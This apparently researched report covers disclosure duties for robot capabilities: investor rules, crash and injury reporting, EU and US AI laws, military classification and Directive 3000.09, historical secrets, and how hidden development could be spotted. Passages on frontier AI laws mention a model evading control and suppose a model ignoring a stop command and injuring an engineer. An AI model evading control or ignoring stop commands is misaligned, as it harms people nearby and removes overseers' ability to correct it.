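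Agility advertises more than $300 million in "committed" orders. The fine print contains details that a press release could have left out. In it, GeekWire found that the whole sum comes from one unnamed customer's contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. Nexithon Technologies adds that the customer is a related party.

Even so, the filings don't show how well Digit works. Neither Agility nor its customer GXO says how many robot-hours Digit took to move its 100,000 totes. The rate would be 100 totes an hour if the work took 1,000 robot-hours, but only 10 if it took 10,000. Agility also doesn't publish how often a person has to help. The number of robots is uncertain too. Agility's slides list eight Digits at the parts maker Schaeffler, while Schaeffler has said three. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* estimates that there are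 about 75 worldwide, with a range of 40 to 150.

US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors but doesn't make them publish everything they know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone does not break the main anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth can. A listed company can therefore usually withhold its robot's success rate, but it takes a legal risk if it calls the robot autonomous without mentioning its remote operators.

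The duty to disclose also depends on whether a fact is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Agility's shareholders would want to know if Digit doubled its speed, but the same advance in an Amazon laboratory might be too small to matter to Amazon's shareholders. Listed companies that make only robots therefore have to disclose much more about them than Amazon or Google do.

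Private companies have no such duty to the public. Crowe notes that Figure, Apptronik and 1X have not published their accounts. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that investors valued Figure at $39 billion in 2025, but a US company doesn't have to publish accounts just because it is large. If its shares are unlisted, it generally has to start reporting once a class of shares has 2,000 registered holders, or 500 who don't meet the legal test for experienced or wealthy investors. Employees who received their shares as pay mostly don't count toward these limits. A company with a few dozen large investors can therefore stay private indefinitely and show them its test results under a confidentiality agreement.

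### Crashes and permits for self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars are robots, and they have the most developed reporting rules because they share public roads with people who never agreed to take part in a test. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

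Companies have to report a crash only if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had a listed result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The 30-second window prevents companies from leaving out crashes in which the software handed back control just before impact.

The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. It narrowed the duty for Level 2 systems, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. If a car in Level 2 mode hits a pole and has to be towed, the manufacturer now has to report it only if the crash also inflated an airbag, sent someone to hospital or met another listed condition. Such a crash can expose a weakness in the software as clearly as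 one that injures somebody. In 2026 NHTSA proposed extending and modifying the programme, and Consumer Reports argued in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reports remain essential.

NHTSA publishes the crash data, but companies can claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Waymo has left its narratives public, while Tesla withheld those for its robotaxis' 2025 crashes in Austin. *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA to obtain withheld crash data, and in 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep the data confidential, arguing that rivals could use it to judge each version of its technology.

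Tesla's argument is reasonable for version numbers, which would let a rival track progress between releases, but much weaker for the narratives. Without the narrative, a record that a car hit a fence at 8 mph doesn't show whether the software misjudged the distance or a remote operator was driving, and that difference matters more to the public than to a competitor. NHTSA could publish the narratives with any technical secrets removed.

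California requires permission before a vehicle drives itself on a public road. Companies apply separately to test with and without a driver, and the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also distinguishes original applications, renewals and modifications. The DMV publishes the list of permit holders, so a driverless permit publicly shows that the company thinks its software can manage without a person in the car.

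California required companies testing self-driving vehicles to file annual *disengagement reports*, which counted how often the software failed or a driver had to take over for safety. The counts were a poor basis for ranking companies because a car on empty suburban roads needs fewer takeovers than one in central San Francisco, and a cautious test driver takes over sooner.

California's DMV changed its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since driverless testing became legal in 2018. Companies now have to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Hard braking happens with or without a test driver, so the measure still works after a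 company removes its drivers.

The rules also require data on miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Collision counts are hard to judge without mileage, because ten collisions would be alarming over 100,000 miles but might be better than human drivers manage over 10 million. Operating hours would similarly help readers judge the 100,000 totes moved by Agility's Digit robots, but no law requires Agility to publish those hours.

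### Machines at work and at home

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, compile a technical file and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine meets EU safety rules. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the file has to describe the system's capabilities, its limits and how the manufacturer tested it. This is close to what an outsider would want to know, but the manufacturer has to show the file only to authorities that give a reason for asking. The manufacturer has to give buyers the instructions, but doesn't have to publish either document.

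An outside body has to examine a machine that uses machine learning only if the learned part performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour". A network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near might qualify, although the wording is open to dispute if the network stops learning before sale. A network that folds towels would not qualify, however skilled it was. The regulation also exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, which can include prototypes. A company can even show an unapproved robot at a trade fair if it puts up a sign saying that the robot doesn't comply.

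The United States does not require comparable approval before sale. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specific to robots. Employers must still report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. OSHA publishes many severe-injury reports with a short description. The duty to report falls on the injured person's employer, which in a warehouse is often the robot's user rather than its maker.

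Manufacturers of household robots must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. The law usually prevents the commission from publishing that report before a recall or legal action unless the company agrees. Manufacturers don't have to report that a remote operator does half of a robot's chores, because that isn't a safety defect.

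Safety standards don't yet fully cover humanoids. Cutting the power usually makes an ordinary industrial arm safe, but a humanoid without power falls over, perhaps onto someone. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. In the meantime, companies can pay for separate checks. New Market Pitch reports that Digit passed a field audit by an OSHA-recognised laboratory in November 2025. Such an audit can make a customer more willing to let people work near the robot, but it doesn't measure performance, such as how many totes the robot drops.

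### Robots under the frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties.

Most specialised robot models are far too small to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. At that rate, the 5-billion-parameter part of π0.7 that controls the robot would need more than 3,000 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A larger project could cross it. If Figure used all of its planned 100,000 graphics processors and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would pass the threshold in 29 days. Even then, the heavier rules would apply to Figure only if its revenue was high enough.

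A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra is a more likely candidate. When a frontier developer releases a model, SB 53 requires a public report that includes its intended uses and the forms of output it supports. Astra can send gripper positions as text, so its developer could accurately list its output as "text" even though it can steer robots. Large developers also have to summarise their assessments of *catastrophic risk*, which the law limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control, so skill at a household task such as loading a dishwasher doesn't meet the definition.

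Developers also have 15 days to report any incident in which loss of control of a frontier model kills or injures even one person, which could include a robot accident. If a model ignored a stop command and drove a robot arm into an engineer, the developer would probably have to report it. A misjudged grasp that crushed a finger probably wouldn't count, because the model would still have been under control. These reports go to California's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the state may learn things about unreleased models that the public doesn't.

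New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Both laws target large frontier developers, so making robots does not by itself bring a company under them.

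The EU AI Act covers robots in two ways, one of which is its rules for high-risk AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI that performs a safety function in a machine as high-risk if the machine needs an outside safety assessment. The developer must keep detailed records but doesn't have to list the product in the Act's public database, which covers other high-risk uses such as recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for products until as late as August 2028.

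The second route is through general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties lists the ability "to control physical systems" among the capabilities to consider when identifying risks. This is the clearest mention of robot control in any of these frontier AI rules. But developers report the results mainly to the EU's AI Office, and the Act doesn't cover research and testing before release unless the testing is in real-world conditions.

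### The lawsuit by Figure's former safety head

An employee can reveal safety information that no regulator has asked for. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that Figure dismissed several safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

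Figure dismissed Gruendel in September 2025, days after what Gruendel's lawyers call the "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). Gruendel also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to a summary on the site AllMind. The complaint is one side's account, but the warning about force is specific enough to test by measuring how hard the robot's arm hits a dummy head at full speed.

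If the refrigerator incident happened as described, it injured nobody, so Figure had no duty to report it to OSHA. Figure was also a private company, so it had no public shareholders to inform. The public learned of the allegations only because a senior employee lost their job and sued.

Whistleblower laws are also a poor way to reveal what robots can do. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including unsafe working conditions, and SB 53 adds protection for certain safety staff at frontier developers. An engineer who revealed that a robot could suddenly assemble a gearbox would not be reporting a danger or a crime, and the employer could probably sue for breach of confidentiality.

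### What a private company may keep to itself

A private US company can lawfully keep almost any robotic skill to itself for as long as it likes, provided that the robot stays off public roads and seriously injures nobody. The deadlines that do exist come from what the company does with the skill:

| What the company has | When a duty to disclose begins | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| A training method or trained policy | Never, if it stays in the laboratory | Nobody |
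| A prototype or fleet on private premises | After a death or severe injury | OSHA learns about the accident |
| A robot for sale in the EU | Before sale | Buyers get instructions, and authorities can ask for test records |
| A self-driving vehicle for California's roads | Before the first test on a public road | The DMV and the public learn that the programme exists |
| Robot skill in a frontier model | At release, and only if it bears on a listed risk | The public gets a summary |
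| Any of these, at a company preparing to list its shares | When it publishes a prospectus, if the skill is material | Investors and the public |

Suppose an unlisted company trains a humanoid to pack mixed orders correctly 999 times in 1,000 and puts 500 of them to work in its own warehouses. It can run them for ten years without publishing the success rate or even announcing that they exist. If one breaks a worker's arm and the worker is admitted to hospital, the injury record may mention a robot but won't include the half-million other orders it packed. If the company lists its shares, it will probably have to describe the fleet and what the fleet earns, but could still leave out how often the robots make mistakes. Patent secrecy orders and defence contracts can even forbid a company to disclose what it has built.

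## What armed forces publish and what they classify

Armed forces spend public money, so they have to tell lawmakers and suppliers something about the robots they want. But they can classify what a robot does, which makes revealing it a crime.

### The public record

| Channel | What outsiders usually learn | What they seldom learn |
|---|---|---|
| Budget documents | Project names, sums, plans for the year | Performance, anything on a classified line |
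| Contract notices | What the military wants, the supplier, the price | How well the machine works |
| Prize competitions | Winners and their machines | Scores, losing entries |
| Research papers | Methods, designs, trial results | What the military did with them |
| Audits | Delays, broken rules, poor records | Details the military considers sensitive |
| Reports to Congress | Often only that a report is due | Most of the contents |

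A contract notice can reveal a military's weaknesses. Harper reports that on 21 August 2026 officials posted a notice on a government website for GroundBreaker 1, the October trial of ground robots. The officials wanted vehicles that could avoid obstacles on their own, cross all kinds of terrain and connect to military networks. A rival could reasonably infer that the Pentagon did not yet have enough vehicles with those abilities.

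Only members of a drone consortium could enter. The consortium exists to award *other transaction agreements*, flexible contracts that bypass many normal purchasing rules. These agreements attract companies that otherwise avoid defence work, but the money is harder to trace because federal spending records have often named a consortium's manager instead of the company that builds the machine.

Research papers contain the most technical detail. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should leave federally funded basic research unrestricted wherever possible, and classify it if national security requires control. A university team funded by the Army can therefore usually publish a new walking method for robots, along with the method's failures.

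Auditors can demand documents that journalists never see, but may have to leave some of what they find out of their public reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed the whole Pentagon about AI. GAO (2022) is the public version of the results, and it omits information that the Pentagon considered sensitive. It recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan for its inventory of AI projects, so some gaps in the public record may exist because the Pentagon's own records were incomplete.

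A GAO audit from October 2026 looked more closely at weapons. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials acknowledged AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. The public learns from an audit like this that such projects exist and where their management falls short, but not how often the systems misidentify targets.

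Leaks reveal some of what armed forces don't publish. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on internal guidance for a new command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed it. A Senate committee had given an earlier clue in June, when it recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems in a draft bill.

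### Replicator on paper

Information about Replicator, a Pentagon plan to buy cheap drones in bulk, appeared in several of these channels. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in a speech on 28 August 2023 and promised to field several thousand autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, warned that the plan presented immense technical and staffing challenges.

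The Pentagon found about $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2024 and requested about the same for 2025. An outsider can use such sums to estimate the largest possible fleet. If the cheapest suitable drone costs $50,000, a billion dollars buys at most 20,000 of them. That estimate could be too low if the programme also receives money from a classified budget line.

In May 2024 the Pentagon named its first purchase, the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment. It said it had also chosen uncrewed boats and defences against drones, but kept some of the systems classified. In November it named three more aerial drones. The makers of the named models advertise their range and weight, but the public couldn't learn how many of each the Pentagon had ordered.

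When the deadline came, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. Outsiders could recognise the shortfall because Hicks had publicly set a number and a date. They had no comparable target for reliability. Although the programme's budget was public, the announcements did not show how often a drone could find its target without help or how many drones one person could direct.

### Classification and special access

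US officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm they expect from its release. Release could cause damage to national security if the information is Confidential, serious damage if it is Secret, and exceptionally grave damage if it is Top Secret. Most records lose their classification automatically after 25 years, though agencies can exempt some, including certain weapon designs.

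To see a classified file, a person needs a clearance and a work-related need to read it. But about 4.2 million people had or qualified for a clearance in 2019, and the military wants tighter control over some projects. It puts these into *special access programmes*, each with its own list of approved people and often its own buildings and computers. The Pentagon acknowledges that some of these programmes exist, and denies the existence of others or refuses to discuss them.

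The defence secretary must report to Congress on special access programmes every year, and must normally notify the four defence committees 30 days before starting one. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary can leave information out of the written report and give it only to the senior member from each party on each committee. As few as eight lawmakers may therefore learn about a secret robot, and few of them will have an engineer on their staff with the security clearance to assess it.

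Some information stays secret because nobody has reviewed an old decision to classify it. According to a memo described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction" in how the Pentagon classifies and declassifies information. The Pentagon is testing whether AI can help. A faster system could let officials release harmless information about robot trials sooner, but it could also find sensitive details in papers they would once have published.

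### Secret money and secret patents

The public can see part of what the United States spends on secret programmes. Congress provided $106.3 billion for intelligence in fiscal 2024, $76.5 billion of it for national programmes and $29.8 billion for military ones. The government publishes almost nothing about how it divides these two totals. Separately, the armed services have lines in their research and purchasing budgets labelled "Classified Programs". None of this gives a figure for robots, because the same lines can pay for satellites, aircraft and software.

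The government can also keep a private inventor's work secret. The patent office shows defence agencies applications that might affect national security, and if an agency objects, the office issues a *secrecy order*. The inventor then can't publish the invention or receive the patent, and anyone who breaks the order risks up to two years in prison. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. At the end of fiscal 2022, 6,057 orders were in force across all fields of technology, according to figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained.

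The government can impose a secrecy order on a company that has never taken government money, although inventors can claim compensation. These orders apply only to inventions that the patent office sees, so a robot maker can avoid the risk by keeping a training method as a trade secret, but the public doesn't learn the method in either case.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons. The text dated 25 January 2023 was still current in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

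An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

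Many military robots never need this review:

| Machine | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supply robot with no weapon | No | The directive excludes unarmed vehicles |
| Armed vehicle that fires only at targets a person has selected | No | It counts as semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a crewed vehicle | No | The directive exempts this kind of defence |
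| Armed vehicle that selects and attacks targets without approval | Yes | It counts as autonomous |
| Approved weapon with substantially different software or targets | Yes, again | The earlier approval no longer covers it |

Under the second row, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if none of its modes is *intended* to work autonomously, even if its software could select a target and fire. The four vehicles that DARPA tested at Fort Knox in October searched for targets but needed a person's approval to engage. If the Pentagon later removed the approval step, the modified vehicles would need senior review. Until then, their ability to act alone could remain untested and unreported.

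Software that isn't on the weapon itself raises a similar problem. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI that combines sensor data and chooses what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise a model at a headquarters could select most of the targets while the drones that attack them count as semi-autonomous. CSIS has a good case, though a very broad definition would also bring ordinary mapping and planning software into the review.

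The directive sets internal rules and doesn't require the Pentagon to publish its decisions. When officials exempt a weapon from senior review, they have to document why, but the record stays inside the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA. This is a significant gap because the CIA has used armed drones.

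The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of asking the Pentagon whether any had gone through it since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials still hadn't publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. The country could have none, a few under review, or some in secret programmes.

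### What Congress has to be told

Since late 2023 Congress has added three reporting requirements. The defence secretary must send all the required information to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses.

- Within 30 days of changing the directive, the secretary must describe the change and explain it.
- Every year until the end of 2029, the secretary must list lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, exempted through a waiver, refused or not finished reviewing. The U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* set the first deadline at 31 December 2025.
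- Within 30 days of issuing a waiver, the secretary must explain why, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. This rule comes from the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

The yearly lists and waiver notices must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. These provisions don't require the committees or the Pentagon to publish the documents, even the unclassified parts. The defence secretary could also put the name of every secret weapon in the annex and leave the main report almost empty.

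The lists also track only decisions about weapons, and don't have to include success rates or the number of machines in service. The four categories don't clearly cover weapons that never needed senior review, such as a supervised anti-drone gun. Even a lawmaker with the full annex could therefore underestimate how much autonomy the armed forces use.

The rules may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how a little-known policy document became the centre of a dispute over AI in war. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force.

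The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to write the review process into law, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping it without Congress's consent. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft, finished on 10 June, would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be more informative than a list of approvals because it would contain evidence of how the weapons perform.

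The same draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office run the tests that reveal the failures, but the Pentagon had cut that office's proposed budget by two thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

### China and Britain

China's government publishes much less about its armed forces. It announced defence spending of 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025 but published no breakdown by weapon programme, so outsiders cannot use the budget to follow a robot from research to purchase. No Chinese counterpart to the GAO publishes critical audits of weapons, and China has no public rulebook as detailed as Directive 3000.09. A revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, also restricts "work secrets", which are not state secrets but might cause harm if disclosed.

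China's armed forces still have to find suppliers. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University published a study of 343 contracts for AI equipment from Chinese military purchasing records for 2020. Some were for autonomous vehicles. Chinese engineers also publish papers and apply for patents. These sources are good evidence of what the military is interested in, but a contract for one vehicle may lead to a fleet or to nothing.

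Britain is closer to the United States in what it publishes. Its National Audit Office reports on defence projects, and the Ministry of Defence has published its policy for military AI. The government has also told Parliament that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them, which is a clearer statement than the US government has made.

That statement is hard to check because the government has not adopted a working definition of a fully autonomous weapon. It is unclear, for example, whether a gun that fires without approval but has an off switch would count. Britain also refuses to comment on its special forces, and its freedom of information law exempts them. A citizen can learn more about British ground robots than about Chinese ones, but mainly about those used by ordinary army units.

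### How long three secrets lasted

The United States hid a working combat aircraft for more than seven years. The F-117, which reflects very little radar energy back to its source, first flew on 18 June 1981. The Air Force based its F-117s at a remote airfield in Nevada and flew them mainly at night. On 10 November 1988 the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft and released one blurred photograph.

Outsiders knew more than the seven years of secrecy suggest. A smaller test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977 and showed that the method worked. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that radar struggled to detect. By 1986 a toy company was selling a model of the supposed stealth fighter. The model had the wrong shape, but such an aircraft did exist. The general idea stayed hidden for less than three years, while the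 shape, numbers and performance stayed hidden for much longer.

The F-117 shows that a military can hide a whole fleet, not just a prototype, if it has empty land and keeps the machines away from the public. But to stay hidden, the pilots trained only at night, which made it hard to practise with other units, and the Air Force wanted to fly by day. A military with a secret force of ground robots would face a similar choice between keeping them out of sight and training them with the soldiers who would use them.

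The Air Force kept a newer aircraft secret for a shorter time. On 15 September 2020 its head of purchasing, Will Roper, announced that it had built and flown a full-scale demonstrator for its next fighter. The budget had already revealed the programme, with a request for about $1 billion, but not the aircraft or its flight. In March 2025 officials disclosed that two demonstrators had flown, one first in 2019 and the other first in 2022. The first had therefore stayed secret for about nine to 20 months, and the second for two to three years.

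This case shows that a known budget doesn't reveal how far the engineers have got. Analysts could see the spending and still think the aircraft was only a design. It also shows that officials may disclose a secret early when they have something to gain. Roper wanted to persuade people that digital design could produce aircraft faster, and an aircraft that had already flown supported his argument.

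British codebreakers kept an idea secret for much longer. In *public-key cryptography*, anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of a different, private key can unlock it. James Ellis, at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out by 1970 that this should be possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. In November 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea, which they had reached independently. GCHQ acknowledged the earlier work in December 1997.

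| What stayed hidden | Reached | Known outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight test of a stealth aircraft's shape | December 1977 | August 1980, in outline | 2 years 9 months |
| F-117 | June 1981 | November 1988 | 7 years 5 months |
| First fighter demonstrator | 2019 | September 2020 | 9 to 20 months |
| Second fighter demonstrator | 2022 | March 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| A method for public-key cryptography | 1973 | 1976, by reinvention | About 3 years |
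| GCHQ's part in inventing it | 1973 | December 1997 | 24 years |

GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for 24 years, but its technical lead lasted only about three. A short written idea is easy to keep secret, but nobody can stop an outsider from having the same idea. GCHQ made little practical use of the method during those years, partly because computers were slow. Diffie and Hellman's publication let thousands of people improve the technique, which a small secret team could not match.

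### Why the known cases mislead

The table includes only secrets that have come out, because nobody can list those that are still hidden. It therefore understates how long secrets typically last. Suppose ten secret projects began in 2000, and five became public after four years while the other five will stay hidden for 40. A historian in 2026 would find only the first five and calculate an average of four years, although the true average is 22.

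Fame can bias the sample in the opposite direction. People remember the F-117 because it stayed secret for seven years, an unusually long time, and they have forgotten many prototypes that leaked within a month. Historians rarely study secret projects that failed, but any estimate of how often secrecy produces a useful lead should include them.

The table can't be used to estimate a typical gap for robots, because the biases can skew the figures in opposite directions and nobody knows their size. It does show that gaps of one to seven years have occurred for complex machines, with large organisations involved. A fairer sample would track every secret programme begun in a given year to its end, but only someone with access to the classified records could compile it.

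### The Army research behind Unitree's robot dogs

The US Army Research Laboratory paid university researchers to improve how four-legged robots move and let them publish the results. Martina traced how Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built on that research.

The joint was one of the hard problems. Many robot arms use a small motor with a high gear ratio, which produces a lot of turning force but makes the joint stiff. A gear ratio of *N* multiplies the motor's turning force by *N*, but it multiplies the motor inertia that the leg has to overcome by *N*². That inertia is multiplied by 10,000 at a ratio of 100 to 1, but by only 36 at 6 to 1.

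Mini Cheetah, a 9 kg robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the lower gear ratio with wide, flat motors strong enough to need little gearing. Its legs could give way slightly on landing, so a jump was less likely to break the gears. The computer could also estimate the force on a foot from the electric current in the motors, which saved the cost of a separate force sensor. Ben Katz, who helped develop the robot, described the motor design in a 2018 thesis, and an MIT team presented the whole robot at a conference in 2019.

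Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's popular Go robots matched Mini Cheetah's almost exactly, "to the millimeter". Gavin Kenneally, who worked on the Army-funded research at the University of Pennsylvania, said the project had essentially become the first Unitree robot to sell in any quantity. Both would benefit from being credited, and Kenneally's company, Ghost Robotics, competes with Unitree. But a former US defence technology official and a third researcher also described the connection, and anyone can check the measurements because the Go robots are on public sale.

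Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had already built a small electric robot dog as a student in Shanghai before Mini Cheetah appeared. Martina found that the company had done nothing underhanded, because the American programme had published its findings to help the whole field. Those findings probably saved Unitree time and money in design, although nobody has measured how much.

Unitree's larger advantage was in production. Its Go2, launched in 2023, cost $1,600. Ghost Robotics sells tougher machines to US special forces, but it makes few of them and charges high prices. Martina attributes the difference between American and Chinese manufacturers largely to subsidies, clusters of component factories and a willingness to accept heavy losses. An American company that read the same papers would still have had to find cheap motors and enough customers to justify a factory.

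Martina reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its public list of firms with ties to China's military, on the grounds that Unitree helps supply the country's defence industry. The listing isn't a sanction, but it limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use. Chinese state television has shown one of them armed on an exercise with Chinese troops. This proves that the military has used at least one Unitree robot, but not that Unitree designed it as a weapon.

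The case is a serious argument for restricting some research. The Army paid for ideas that a rival country's industry used, and the Pentagon responded only after Unitree's robots were on sale around the world. Classifying the motor design and control methods might have delayed Unitree.

The same publications also helped American researchers, and Ghost Robotics grew out of the programme. Amanda Ligon, a spokesperson for the Army laboratory, told Martina that the research had strengthened American robotics more widely. Classifying the programme would have excluded many of the students and companies that developed the ideas further. Classification would also have protected much less once a company sold the robot, because a competitor could buy one, take it apart and measure the gears.

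## Whether hidden robotic development could outpace public knowledge

A competitor can buy a robot and take it apart only if it knows the robot exists. To keep an advanced robot unknown, a developer has to hide every part of the work that would reveal it. A trained model is easier to hide than a factory because it is only a file, while a factory needs a building, a power supply and hundreds of workers, who talk about their jobs outside work.

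### The parts of a hidden lead

| Part | What the developer has to hide | What usually gives it away | How long it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A file, and the people who have tested it | A release, a leak, staff who leave | Months to years |
| Robot data | Operators, robot stations, recordings | Job ads, contractors who talk | About a year at large scale |
| Hardware | Designs, suppliers, working machines | Parts orders, specialist hiring, patents | One to several years |
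| Testing | Rooms or open ground, crashes, repairs | Witnesses and aerial images, if outdoors | Years indoors, much less outdoors |
| Production | A factory, parts by the thousand, a large workforce | Leases, permits, shipments | Weeks to months |

The times in the last column are estimates based on what became known about OpenAI's robot laboratory and on the few military secrets with known dates.

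The model is the easiest part of a robotics project to hide. At two bytes per parameter, the 5-billion-parameter network that controls robots in π0.7 takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. Training a frontier model occupies a large data centre for months, but the building looks the same from outside whether or not the model will control robots.

A developer doesn't always need all five parts. The first people to steer a robot with GPT-6 Astra used a finished model and a cheap arm, without new robot data or a factory. Such a capability can exist with almost nothing for outsiders to notice.

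### How outsiders find out

A secret becomes much harder to keep as more people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 20 then has an 82 percent chance of keeping the secret for the year (0.99²⁰), while a workforce of 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. If the threat of prison cuts each person's chance of revealing it to 0.1 percent, the workforce of 500 has a 61 percent chance of keeping the secret for one year and an 8 percent chance of keeping it for five. These rates are invented, but they show why armed forces can hide larger projects than companies can, and why even armed forces struggle to hide a large project for long.

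Parts orders also become harder to hide as a project grows. If a humanoid needs 30 gearboxes, ten prototypes need 300, an order that a supplier would hardly notice. A thousand robots need 30,000, and the supplier may have to add machines or turn other customers away. Data firms sell US customs records of sea cargo, which often name the importer. But an importer can ask customs to withhold its name, and the records leave out air freight.

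Patents come too late to give much warning. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after the first filing, and an inventor who files only in the United States can ask the office not to publish until it grants the patent. Patents are more useful for working out later who knew what and when.

Satellite images show buildings and vehicles better than they show robots. The sharpest commercial images have a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel. A three-metre ground vehicle is ten pixels long, so an analyst could count the vehicles parked on a test range, but a humanoid seen from above covers only about two pixels. An analyst could also notice a new factory or a fuller car park, but couldn't tell from the images how well the robots inside perform tasks.

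Ground vehicles and drones eventually have to train outdoors, where people may see them. Robot arms and most humanoids can do nearly all their testing indoors, so the most useful signs of their development come from hiring, property records and the people involved.

### OpenAI's robot laboratory

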